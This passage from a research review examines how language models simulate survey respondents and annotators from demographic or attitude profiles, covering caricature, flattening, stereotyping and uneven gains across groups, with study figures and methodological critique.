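Six instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, then predicted each respondent's answer. In the two methods that use a language model to choose, the same model also made the predictions.

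Selecting items by correlation gave the best results, and selecting by either correlation or feature importance worked better than letting the language models choose. Fröhling and colleagues take this as a first sign that the models' internal links between answers resemble those in real survey data. The result fits the linear relationship Hu and Collier found, since a strongly correlated item explains a lot of variance.

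The models' choices were also inconsistent. Fröhling and colleagues repeated the set selection with the list in a different order each time, 100 times for the smaller models and 30 for the two largest. For the smallest models, the most frequently chosen item for a question appeared in only about 15% of runs on average, compared with 57% for Llama 3.3 70B. Rankings by importance score showed only weak to moderate agreement between runs.

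Correlation and feature importance have the same advantage as Ma and Powell's dissimilar statements because they rely on people's answers to the target question. Fröhling and colleagues suggest using existing data on the same question or a similar one. This would work for a survey repeated every few years, but not for a new subject.

Whether the winning items were demographics or attitudes matters for comparing labels with values, but Fröhling and colleagues did not analyse which items the methods chose. They did classify the items in each survey, and attitudes greatly outnumber demographics.

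| Survey | Respondents | All items | Socio-demographic | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US General Social Survey, 2024 | 3,309 | 207 | 38 | 74 |
| German General Social Survey, 2023 | 5,246 | 582 | 52 | 224 |
| World Values Survey, US, 2017 | 2,596 | 337 | 28 | 203 |
| World Values Survey, Germany, 2018 | 1,528 | 348 | 31 | 203 |

Even five items chosen at random would, on average, include more attitudes than demographics. The most correlated items probably include a still larger share of attitudes, because attitude surveys ask blocks of similar questions. The World Values Survey, for example, asks which of several kinds of people a respondent would object to having as neighbours. Fröhling and colleagues removed duplicates and kept the target questions out of the profiles, but questions very similar to a target could remain. Hwang and colleagues' retrieved opinions raise the same doubt.

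Other work that Fröhling and colleagues review suggests that adding content to a profile does not always help. Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, lowered performance on objective tasks by up to 30 percentage points. Giorgi and colleagues (2024) found that, of the traits they put in profiles, political ideology influenced the model's output most and gender least.

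Detailed profiles can also simulate survey answers less accurately than a single label if the details come from an unsuitable source. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write profiles from people's film reviews or shopping histories, then used the profiles to simulate how demographic groups answer surveys. They measured total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated and real distributions to match. On the US General Social Survey, the distance was 0.169 with no profile, 0.169 with profiles from film reviews and 0.163 with profiles from shopping. A single label such as "You are Male" reduced it to 0.151.

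This test favours labels because the label defines the group being predicted. Lee and colleagues also attribute much of the failure to the model assigning profiles to the wrong demographic group, and results improved substantially when they used people's true demographics instead. Profiles written from a person's other answers in the same survey worked better still, and improved with more answers.

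### Contested questions and near-unanimous ones

Fröhling and colleagues chose their target questions to test whether profiles help more when people disagree. For answers with no natural order, they measured disagreement by normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of people who choose each option and n is the number of options. A yes/no question scores 1 if people split evenly and 0.47 if they split 90 to 10. For ordered answers, the measure is dissention, which also reflects how far apart the answers are. On a five-point scale, it is 1 if half the people choose each extreme and about 0.57 if they spread evenly over all five options. The selected questions were the five most and five least contested of each type from each survey.

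Profiles brought the models' predictions closer to the real distribution of answers on contested questions, but moved them further from it on questions where most people agree. This pattern was generally weaker in the German surveys, and most of the exceptions were in the German General Social Survey.

The result without profiles arises because an instruction-tuned model tends to give the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, even over thousands of repetitions. The more people disagree, the worse a single repeated answer matches the distribution of their answers. The study measures this mismatch with Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. A model that always answers yes scores 0.16 when 95% of people say yes and 0.56 when half do.

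Profiles make the prompts differ, so the answers vary more. On a contested question, some of that variety would help even if the profiles described the wrong people. Fröhling and colleagues did not test profiles made of randomly chosen items, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from variety alone. But all six methods beat the models without profiles, including the one that picks the same five items for every question.

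Part of the contrast also comes from the measure, which gives a larger distance for the same error when nearly everyone agrees. Predicting 60% when the truth is 50% gives a distance of 0.09, while predicting 85% when the truth is 95% gives 0.14. Fröhling and colleagues also suggest that on near-unanimous questions, the extra facts move the model away from a default answer that was already right.

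Their finding seems to contradict two annotation studies they cite, by Sarumi and colleagues (2024) and Brown and colleagues (2025), in which models reproduced human ratings better where annotators agreed. Much of the conflict disappears once we distinguish a model's accuracy from the improvement a profile brings. If all five annotators call a comment harmless, a model can be right about all of them without a profile, which leaves nothing for a profile to improve. If they split three to two, the answer the model gives without a profile is right for three at most. A profile might raise that to four, which is an improvement but still less accurate than five out of five. Beck and colleagues found a slight tendency for labels to help more on datasets with low agreement, which fits this account.

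Hu and Collier also found that how much a profile helps depends on the kind of disagreement. They sorted texts by how evenly the ratings spread over the options (entropy) and by how far apart the ratings were (standard deviation). Profiles reduced the average error most when annotators gave many different ratings that were close together, such as 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and less when the ratings ran from 0 to 4. A profile could shift a prediction from 3 to 4, but rarely from one end of the scale to the other. Dissention is highest when people choose opposite ends of the scale, so some of Fröhling and colleagues' contested questions involve the kind of disagreement for which Hu and Collier saw smaller gains.

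The studies also scored predictions differently. Hu and Collier compared each prediction with the rating that person gave, while Fröhling and colleagues added up their predictions for individual respondents and scored only the totals. Totals can hide the most individual errors on contested questions. If 95% of people say yes and the model predicts exactly 95%, at least 90% of its individual predictions must be right, but if people split evenly and the model predicts an even split, all of its individual predictions could be wrong.

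## Caricature in text written for a demographic persona

Free text reveals much more than a choice on a rating scale about how a model pictures the person it is simulating. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, had GPT-4 write online forum comments as different kinds of people. On computers and electronics, the comments for "a person" were about computers, while those for "a nonbinary person" were about identity and LGBTQ+ activism. Other topics had the same problem. One nonbinary persona's comment on reading guitar music praised guitarists for being accepting, and another on cars asked for gender-neutral designs. The comments on cars for "a man" reviewed a Ford Mustang and a Honda Civic.

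Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these results are out of date. The measure is still worth understanding because later studies have reused it.

### Two tests for caricature

A caricature exaggerates the features that set its subject apart. For Cheng and colleagues, text written for a persona is a caricature if it passes two tests. In the individuation test, the text has to be distinguishable from text written for no one in particular. In the exaggeration test, it has to amplify the group's supposed traits at the expense of the topic. Individuation alone is not a fault, since groups do differ. A model that wrote the same comment on abortion for liberals and conservatives would simulate them poorly.

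Both tests need reference texts. For one set, the researchers kept the topic and replaced the group with "a person". For the other, they kept the group and dropped the topic, so they asked only for a forum comment by, for example, a conservative person.

The measure of individuation was how accurately a classifier, using embeddings of the texts, could tell the persona's comments from the default person's comments on the same topic. There were 100 texts of each kind. The classifier was trained on 160 of the 200 and tested on the other 40. An accuracy of 50% means it could not tell the two kinds apart.

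Measuring exaggeration takes more steps. The researchers first found the words that statistically distinguish the persona's topic-free comments from the default person's comments on the topic. For a conservative writing about personal care and style, the persona words include "government", "traditional" and "responsibility", and the topic words include "products" and "skincare". They then averaged the embeddings of sentences containing these words, which gave one point for the persona and one for the topic. The direction from the topic point to the persona point is the axis. Each text's cosine similarity to that axis, which runs from −1 to 1, shows how far it leans towards the persona. Averaging over the texts in each set and rescaling gives the score:

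exaggeration = (persona on topic − default on topic) / (persona without topic − default on topic)

Suppose the default person's comments on skincare have an average similarity of −0.2, and the conservative's topic-free comments average 0.6. If the conservative's comments on skincare average 0.2, the score is (0.2 + 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5, because they lie halfway between the default person's comments on skincare and the conservative's topic-free comments. If they averaged −0.1 instead, the score would be 0.125.

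### What GPT-4 exaggerated

The forum experiment used 15 personas: five racial or ethnic groups, three genders, three political ideologies, three ages and a plain "person". It covered 30 pairs of topics, each with a general and a specific version, such as "abortion" and "should abortion be legal?" Half the pairs came from a how-to website and half from a site about public controversies. A second experiment interviewed the same personas with 30 contentious questions from OpinionQA, leaving out the answer options. GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each combination.

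The classifier beat chance for every persona. In the interviews, its accuracy was above 95% for each one, because the answers varied so little that even small differences between personas were easy to detect. Individuation therefore did little to distinguish the worst cases from the mild ones, so the comparison depends on exaggeration.

In the forum setting, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. The interviews gave a similar list, with the 80-year-old in place of the Black persona. The "man", "woman" and Asian personas scored low.

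General topics such as health, relationships and education also led to more exaggeration than specific ones. The researchers tested this with a series of prompts that narrowed from "health" to a detailed question about social media and mental health, and exaggeration scores fell as the prompts became more specific. A likely reason is that a one-word topic gives the model little to write about except the persona. The researchers recommend asking specific questions.

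Everyday topics also produced more exaggeration than controversial ones, and the gap was widest for the conservative and liberal personas. A conservative's politics are relevant to an answer about the minimum wage but much less relevant to one about skincare.

### What the score leaves out

A persona can get a low score even when the model writes stereotyped text for it. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no set topic, it produced enthusiastic reviews of vacuum cleaners, and the persona words for "woman" included "vacuum", "cleaner" and "suction". The score depends on whether the woman's comments on other subjects lean towards vacuum cleaners. They mostly don't, so the score is low, even though the stereotype is plain in the reference text.

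The calculation includes no text by real people, so it can also give a high score to text that isn't a caricature. If real nonbinary people often mention gender in forum posts, a faithful simulation would get a high score. The persona words also tend to include the group's own name, such as "Hispanic" or "nonbinary", so a phrase like "as a Hispanic person" can raise the score even if the text contains no stereotype. Cheng and colleagues note that models tend to default to Western, white and masculine perspectives, so "a person" is not a neutral reference point. This may help explain why the "man" persona seems so free of caricature.

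*Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with language models, reran the forum experiment with the original personas and topics. The rerun used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is older than GPT-4, so it can't show whether newer models exaggerate less.

### Comparing personas with real people

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, collected the missing human text from 3,200 participants, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers collected 100 answers of each kind per group and compared them with answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models.

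In this study, misportrayal means that a model's answers are closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to what group members write. One GPT-4 answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, dwelt on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The study tested four models on six measures of similarity, giving 24 comparisons per question for each group. On the question of what it is like to belong to the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people.

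On two political questions, the count was 32 of 48 for nonbinary people but 15 for White people. In annotation tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, the effect disappeared because the personas hardly changed the answers. That fits Hu and Collier's finding that profiles explain little of the variation in most annotation data.

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to the training text. Online writing seldom records its author's identity, and when it names a group, the author is often an outsider. If so, a name might work better than a label, because names appear next to what people write. The researchers tested eight names, including "Darnell Pierre" in place of "a Black man". Names usually brought the model's answers closer to what group members wrote for Black men and women, but helped less for White men and women. A name still gives the model no information about what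 the individual thinks.

The second problem is flattening, in which a model's answers for a group vary less than the answers its members give. All four models did this on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. The models often described nonbinary life as a struggle to have one's pronouns respected, while one human participant reported using both "he" and "they" and said it was complicated.

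Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, did not make GPT-4's answers as varied in meaning as people's, even at 1.4, where the model was producing nonsense.

The paper attributes flattening to cross-entropy, the loss function used in training, because it rewards likely text, but this explanation is doubtful. If 70% of people write yes and 30% write no, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives yes a probability of 70%, so in principle it rewards matching the whole distribution. Later training to follow instructions and please raters is a more likely cause. All four models had been through some form of instruction tuning, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

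Some people use personas only to get a wide range of answers, for example when brainstorming how a product might cause harm. For this use, the researchers also tested personas without demographic labels, based on personality types, political leanings, astrological signs or short personal descriptions that mention things like a pet and a favourite meal. These produced at least as much variety as demographic labels, so the labels aren't necessary for this purpose. But variety is not evidence that the answers resemble those of real people, since even astrological signs can produce it.

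### When a stated view conflicts with the label

The ideology label "conservative" was among the most exaggerated personas in GPT-4's forum comments, so describing people by their beliefs does not always prevent caricature. A specific value statement might produce less caricature than a one-word ideology label, because it leaves the model less to fill in.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tests personas that combine a label with a specific view, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. It calls a persona incongruous if the label makes the view less likely among real survey respondents. Such combinations are common. Among Americans who identify as liberal or conservative, 44.5% hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

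The study used 60 views on politics, race and gender, and seven models from the Llama 2, Tulu 2 and GPT-3.5 families, which are all now old. Each model wrote statements for each view with no label, with a label that fit the view, and with one that clashed with it. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned view, and its judgements agreed closely with human raters' judgements.

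| Subject of the view | View alone | With a fitting label | With a clashing label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

When the prompt stated a persona's view, adding a demographic label that fit the view barely helped models express it, and adding one that clashed made them clearly worse at it. With clashing labels, nearly a quarter of the political statements failed to support the view in the prompt, and models often wrote the stereotypical opinion instead. This is some of the clearest evidence for leaving labels out when the relevant opinion is available, though each persona had only one opinion and models had to repeat it rather than predict anything new.

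Liu and colleagues also adapted the two caricature tests. They first removed phrases such as "as a politically conservative individual", which would have made individuation trivial. Average exaggeration was 0.146 for personas whose assigned view fit their demographic and 0.114 for those whose view clashed with it, so an unusual view reduced caricature somewhat. However, they scored only statements that supported the assigned view, so the averages exclude cases where the model fell back on the stereotype.

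Their results also suggest that training on preference data may contribute to flattening. Tulu 2 models tuned only on example answers wrote more varied statements than versions also trained on preference data. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the assigned views best, expressing the right opinion nearly every time, but its statements were by far the least varied, so people who shared a view sounded alike.

### Attitudes and personal history can be exaggerated too

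*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) comes closer to comparing labels with attitudes on recent models. The researchers built personas from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies and removed political content in stages. The full persona contained demographics, ideology, the problems the person considered most important, party, past vote, and lists of groups and people they love or hate. These lists came from ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, with 90 or more written as "you love" and 10 or less as "you hate".

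With the full persona, GPT-4o-mini exaggerated the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 15 points. Removing the love and hate statements brought the gap back to the level in the survey. But every simulated Democrat still described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican described Democrats the same way, until the researchers also removed the party label. The survey had no comparable questions about character, but unanimity on both sides is hard to believe. The other models, including GPT-5.4-mini, gave consistent results.

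So the attitude statements and the label each caused a separate distortion. The attitude statements crudely turned a number on a scale into love or hatred. The researchers also suggest that salience is part of the problem. A survey records a position on every question, even those the respondent hardly cares about, and a persona then presents each position as an instruction to act on. Adding "you love soccer" or "you hate soccer" did not make the text less political. A value statement that includes how much the person cares might avoid some of this, but the experiment did not test that.

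Removing party and vote from the personas did not fully solve the problem either, because their feelings about the parties were then less polarised than those of the real respondents. These personas still included an ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and a list of important problems.

Prompting a model with a person's own words can also produce caricature. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 real users of X during the 2024 US election and compared the models' replies with the users' own replies to the same posts. One prompt gave only the user's political leaning, while the other gave the user's name, biography and 30 past tweets.

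Political leaning alone had a weak effect. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users were recognisably Republican about 45% of the time. Adding the tweets raised this to 95%, but it also cut the share of neutral replies for politically neutral users from 71% to 13%. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did, and some campaign hashtags 10 to 15 times as often. With the tweets, some models also wrote more toxic replies than the users had, and replies for right-leaning users were more distorted than those for left-leaning users.

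These tweets all came from a dataset about the election, so they showed the most political side of each person. A wider sample of someone's writing might have produced a milder imitation. The weak effect of political leaning, compared with GPT-4's exaggerated conservatives, is less surprising given how the setups differed. Nudo and colleagues gave the leaning as a number from −1 to 1 and asked for short replies to particular political posts, while GPT-4 had exaggerated most on broad, apolitical subjects.

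Studies disagree on whether more detail generally helps. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found that more detailed and realistic profiles bring simulated personality scores closer to human ones. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that more complex descriptions make personas behave more alike. The source of the detail may matter. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that simulated opinions became more skewed as a model wrote more of the persona. Simulations using one kind of model-written persona predicted that the Democrats would win every state in 2024.

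### Flattening in newer models

For newer models, the most detailed evidence on flattening comes from survey answers. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and asked 55 questions about values. For each respondent, they checked whether the model's answers were closer than the respondent's own answers to the typical answers of the respondent's demographic group. If the model's answers varied as much as real people's do, this would be true for about half of the respondents. It was true for 80.8% with GPT-5.1 and 83.2% with Qwen2.5-72B.

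Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but a high rate partly reflects how little information the labels provide. As in the carbon-tax example, the best guess from labels alone is the group's typical answer.

The researchers also replaced the profile with a conversation in which the user asks for career or investment advice. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1. The first column of figures is the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. This correlation is fairly high even without a profile, partly because almost everyone gives higher numbers to some questions than to others.

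| Information given to GPT-5.1 | Correlation with the person's answers | People pulled towards their group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.584 | – |
| Demographic profile | 0.613 | 80.8% |
| Conversation about careers | 0.539 | 20.7% |
| Conversation about investments | 0.574 | 44.1% |

With either conversation, GPT-5.1's answers correlated less with people's own than when it had no information about them, which counts against the paper's reading of the lower rates as a sign that conversation preserves individuality. The conversations couldn't have given it much information about anyone's values, because another model had invented them from the same demographic profiles. Its answers became more distinctive but no closer to the person's own. In a check on 80 real conversations, three of four models also gave answers further from the group's typical ones, but the check didn't measure accuracy.

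In a preliminary test, Zhong and colleagues added survey information about people's values to the demographic profiles given to GPT-5.1. The share of people pulled towards their group rose from 81.4% to 93.3%, which suggests that adding values may not cancel out the effect of labels. But the test does not show what GPT-5.1 would do with the values alone, because the labels stayed in the prompt and the added values were correlated with demographics.

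## Asking models to judge as a member of a named group

A model given a demographic label has to rely on its own picture of the group. That picture can be wrong, and caricature in open-ended text is one sign of this. Ratings allow a more direct check, because real members of the group have often rated the same texts. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used such ratings to test whether naming a group brings a model's judgements closer to the group's.

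The study used 7,210 texts from DEMO, a collection of earlier annotation datasets. The models rated workplace emails for politeness, tweets for intimacy and Reddit comments for offensiveness, each on a five-point scale. The study compared these ratings with 43,402 ratings from 971 annotators, about six per text. The 23 open-weight models had 4 billion to 70 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. Eleven were base models, and the other twelve were the instruction-tuned versions of those eleven and one additional instruction-tuned Qwen model.

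Each model rated each text once with no profile and again with profiles that gave one or two of the annotator's traits (gender, age, race or education). The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the five options so that they could compare this distribution with that of the group's ratings.

### Scoring the effect of a profile

Similarity between a model's ratings and a group's is the same rescaled earth mover's distance that Santurkar and colleagues used for opinion polls. The effect of a profile is the change in that score:

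change in similarity = similarity with the profile − similarity without it

Both similarities use the ratings of the group named in the profile. A positive change means the profile brought the model closer to that group.

The paper illustrates this with a sweary Reddit comment about old men who "tell women what they can and can't do with their bodies". Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very).

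| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 70B, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Llama 70B, "man" profile | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama 70B, "woman" profile | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The distance is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals, taken from left to right. For the men, the totals after the first four options are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. For the model with no profile, they are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99. The gaps add up to 0.97 of a possible four steps, so the similarity is 1 − 0.97/4 = 0.76. With the "man" profile, it rises to 0.91, a change of about +0.15. For the women, similarity rises from 0.64 to 0.67, a change of about +0.04.

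The men and women gave the same average rating, so a score based on averages would have missed the difference between their ratings. But a positive change can make a model look better than it is. With the "woman" profile, Llama moved slightly closer to the women's ratings but did not reproduce their disagreement. It put 84% on "not offensive at all", although one of the four women had chosen "very offensive".

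### Whose ratings models match by default

With no profile, the models' ratings were closest overall to those of White and college-educated annotators. Similarity was higher for White annotators than for Black annotators, by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Similarity to men and to women differed by less than 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

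The base models' racial gap is probably much smaller than it looks. These models spread their probability almost evenly over the options. A flat prediction like this scores 1 against five annotators who each pick a different option, but at most 0.7 against a single annotator, which favors groups with more annotators per text. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random annotator per group for each text, the base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps also shrank, but all of these models remained closer to White annotators.

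The default also varies by task. On the offensiveness task, the average White–Black gap for instruction-tuned models was only 0.023, and nine of the twelve models were closest to annotators with a high-school education or less.

Two earlier studies found a similar racial default. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o's and Claude's offensiveness ratings were about 0.2 scale points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators'. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found a gap in the same direction in nine older models. But both studies used POPQUORN, which also supplied Occhipinti and colleagues' politeness and offensiveness ratings, so the findings may agree partly because they rely on the same annotators.

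*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) offers a better check, testing GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets. The only demographic difference that held in all five was a small gap between White and Black annotators. Gender, ethnicity and dataset together did little to predict whether a model and an annotator chose the same rating, with a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of explained variance) of 0.015. Adding the difficulty of the text, the annotator's sensitivity and agreement within the group raised this to 0.213, though some of the increase may come from the annotator's own rating, which the researchers added at the same time.

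### Gains for some groups and losses for others

Profiles raised similarity for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they raised it for five, lowered it for five and made no difference for two, so the average effect was close to zero.

The effect varied widely between groups around that average. For instruction-tuned models, the "Black" profile lowered similarity to Black annotators by 0.033 over the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. A loss of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's probability one step further from the group's ratings. Naming both "woman" and "Black" lowered similarity on offensiveness by 0.087, the largest loss in the study. The "Asian" and "woman" profiles each lowered it by 0.035 on that task. Over all tasks, profiles for White people, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education raised similarity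 slightly.

Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups, but that is only roughly right. Women are not a minority, and annotators with graduate degrees lost while those with the least education gained. The losses were also concentrated on offensiveness, and no minority profile did any harm on politeness.

The gains also depended on the prompt's wording. In a second version, an interviewer asked for background and the profile appeared as the model's own reply. With this version, profiles lowered instruction-tuned models' similarity to all 16 groups, including White people and men. Profiles therefore lowered similarity to Black annotators with both wordings, but raised similarity to White annotators only with the first.

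Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of attributes on five open models. Race was the only attribute that ever improved agreement on offensiveness, and it did so for Qwen and Mistral. This need not contradict the other findings on race, because their score pools all annotators, and Alipour and colleagues put the White share of POPQUORN at 79%. A gain for White annotators could easily outweigh a loss for Black annotators. On politeness, adding race lowered Llama's agreement with annotators from a weighted kappa of 0.349 to 0.252.

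### Exaggerated and invented differences

Occhipinti and colleagues compared how far a group's average rating lies from the average of all annotators with how far the group's profile moves the model's average rating. If the model's picture of the group were accurate, the two numbers would be about equal. The table puts ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the five-point scale is 0.25.

| Task and group | Real difference | Shift in base models | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
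|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness: Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness: men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |
| Offensiveness: women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Politeness: White | −0.001 | +0.054 | +0.051 |
| Politeness: Black | +0.028 | +0.022 | +0.003 |
| Politeness: Asian | −0.027 | +0.047 | +0.029 |

Black annotators found the comments somewhat more offensive than average, but the "Black" profile shifted instruction-tuned models' ratings by about 50% more than the real difference. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the "woman" profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated emails as less polite than average, but the "Asian" profile made the models rate them as more polite.

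Exaggeration explains only part of the loss for Black annotators. Similarity and average rating both count a move from one end of the scale to the other as 1, so a purely upward shift of 0.080 can lower similarity by at most 0.080. The loss was 0.074, so nearly all of the movement took the models further from Black annotators' ratings. If the models had started at the overall human average, the first 0.052 of the shift would have brought them closer. They must mostly have started too high, so even a shift of exactly the right size would have made the match worse.

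On politeness, by contrast, the models' ratings started too low, at 0.38 compared with a human average of 0.58, so raising them tended to improve the match. Only 5 of the 11 gender and race profiles moved ratings in the direction the group actually differed. Much of the improvement therefore came from correcting a general error, as it seemed to in Hu and Collier's experiment on forum comments.

Comparing two profiles with each other removes any shift in ratings that both produce. Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.070 higher than White annotators'. The difference between the corresponding profiles was 0.075 for base models and 0.106 for instruction-tuned models. The "Asian" profile lowered instruction-tuned models' politeness ratings by 0.022 relative to the "White" profile, close to the 0.026 difference between annotators, so the wrong sign in the table comes from a shift that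 both profiles produced. Even in these comparisons, instruction-tuned models showed a gap of 0.043 between women and men on offensiveness that was absent among annotators, and they reversed the difference between Black and White annotators on politeness.

Some of the shared shift in ratings may have little to do with demographics. Schäfer and colleagues also tried placebo profiles, with details such as a house number and a zodiac sign. These sometimes changed the ratings more than demographic profiles did, especially on offensiveness, although the changes weren't consistent for any particular detail. Occhipinti and colleagues didn't test placebo profiles.

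If much of the error comes from the general level of the ratings, showing a model some examples should help more than naming a group. Results in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) fit this prediction. On offensiveness, Claude Haiku 4.5's error was 28.9% with a plain prompt, 48.4% with a persona and 5.3% with a few examples.

### Why instruction tuning is a suspect

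Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning makes the effect of a profile uneven across groups, because they compared the same models before and after tuning. In the base versions, adding a profile made the model's judgments more similar to those of every group. In the instruction-tuned versions, it increased similarity for some groups and reduced it for others. Model family and size were the same within each pair, so neither explains the difference.

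The comparison is imperfect because the versions also differed in other ways. Instruction-tuned models received the prompt in a chat format, while base models received plain text. Base models also started 0.077 lower in similarity, which left more room for improvement. Their gain could have been an artefact of their nearly flat predictions, so the researchers also measured mode accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct only if the model's most likely option is the group's most common rating. Base models still gained more on average by that measure, at 0.032 compared with 0.014 for instruction-tuned models.

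In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation. They compared 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 20 datasets of human answers. Instruction tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points out of 100 on questions where people largely agreed, but made them worse where people disagreed most. They attribute this decline to training with a reward, which encourages a model to concentrate on one preferred answer.

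This can explain why instruction-tuned models are overconfident, but not why the word "Black" or "woman" raises their offensiveness ratings. Safety training may have taught them to predict offence when a prompt names a group that is often a target of abuse. None of these experiments tested that explanation, though Sun and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Tulu 2 refused relatively often to rate offensiveness, particularly when the prompt named a group such as Black people. Refusals cannot explain the newer result, because every instruction-tuned model put at least 99.7% of its probability on the five options.

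How researchers read the models' answers could matter more. Hu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models predict the distribution of human answers much better when they write out percentages than when researchers take the probabilities of the answer letters. Occhipinti and colleagues used the letter probabilities and did not check them against the answers the models would have written.

### Why larger models are not easier to steer

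Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones matched annotators better overall, with a correlation of 0.85 between similarity and the logarithm of size. But across all 23 models, size had almost no correlation with how much a profile helped (0.016). Larger models seem to make fewer errors that would make them wrong about every group, without getting better at predicting how one group's ratings differ from the rest.

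*SimBench* has a similar result for much larger models. Scores generally rose with size, but all five of the strong models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when asked to predict a specific group than when asked about the general population. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the typical loss is probably smaller.

### Whether too few annotators explain the losses

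With six ratings per text, the "group distribution" for Black or Asian annotators is often one person's rating. It is therefore very noisy, and any single similarity score is unreliable. The change in similarity is less affected by this noise because it compares two predictions with the same group distribution. Noise alone should not consistently lower one group's similarity over many texts, unless the profile also makes the model's predictions more or less spread out.

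Mode accuracy removes the influence of spread, and the effect kept the same sign for 14 of the 16 groups when measured this way. The researchers also resampled the annotators and models 2,000 times. The 95% intervals excluded zero for both the "Black" profile's overall effect (−0.048 to −0.020) and the effect of "woman" with "Black" on offensiveness (−0.132 to −0.051).

These checks handle the small number of ratings per text well, but are less good at handling the small number of annotators. Only 251 people rated offensiveness, each rating about 50 comments. If around 13% of them were Black, the share that Alipour and colleagues give for POPQUORN, the result depends on about 33 people. A few unusually sensitive annotators could affect hundreds of ratings, and resampling the ratings of each text would not reveal this. Repeating the study with new annotators would be more convincing than running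 more checks on the same data.

### Asking about a group instead of speaking as a member

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) had at least 50 members of each group rate every comment for toxicity. They then asked models to estimate what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of ratings from three to five women.

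That is a good result for estimating averages, but it may reflect an understanding of the comment more than of women's views. Human guessers beat most of the models at predicting how men's ratings of a comment differ from non-binary people's. In a second dataset, error increased as groups became more specific, and it generally increased as racial groups became less common.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that profiles do improve predictions of group averages. The models gave a yes-or-no offensiveness judgement for each annotator, and the researchers averaged these judgements by group. Adding profiles reduced the prompted models' mean squared error from 0.263 to 0.230. As in Fröhling and colleagues' surveys, some of this improvement may come simply from profiles making the answers more varied. Models that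 received a profile without instructions to reason about it predicted no group-specific shift in the vast majority of cases.

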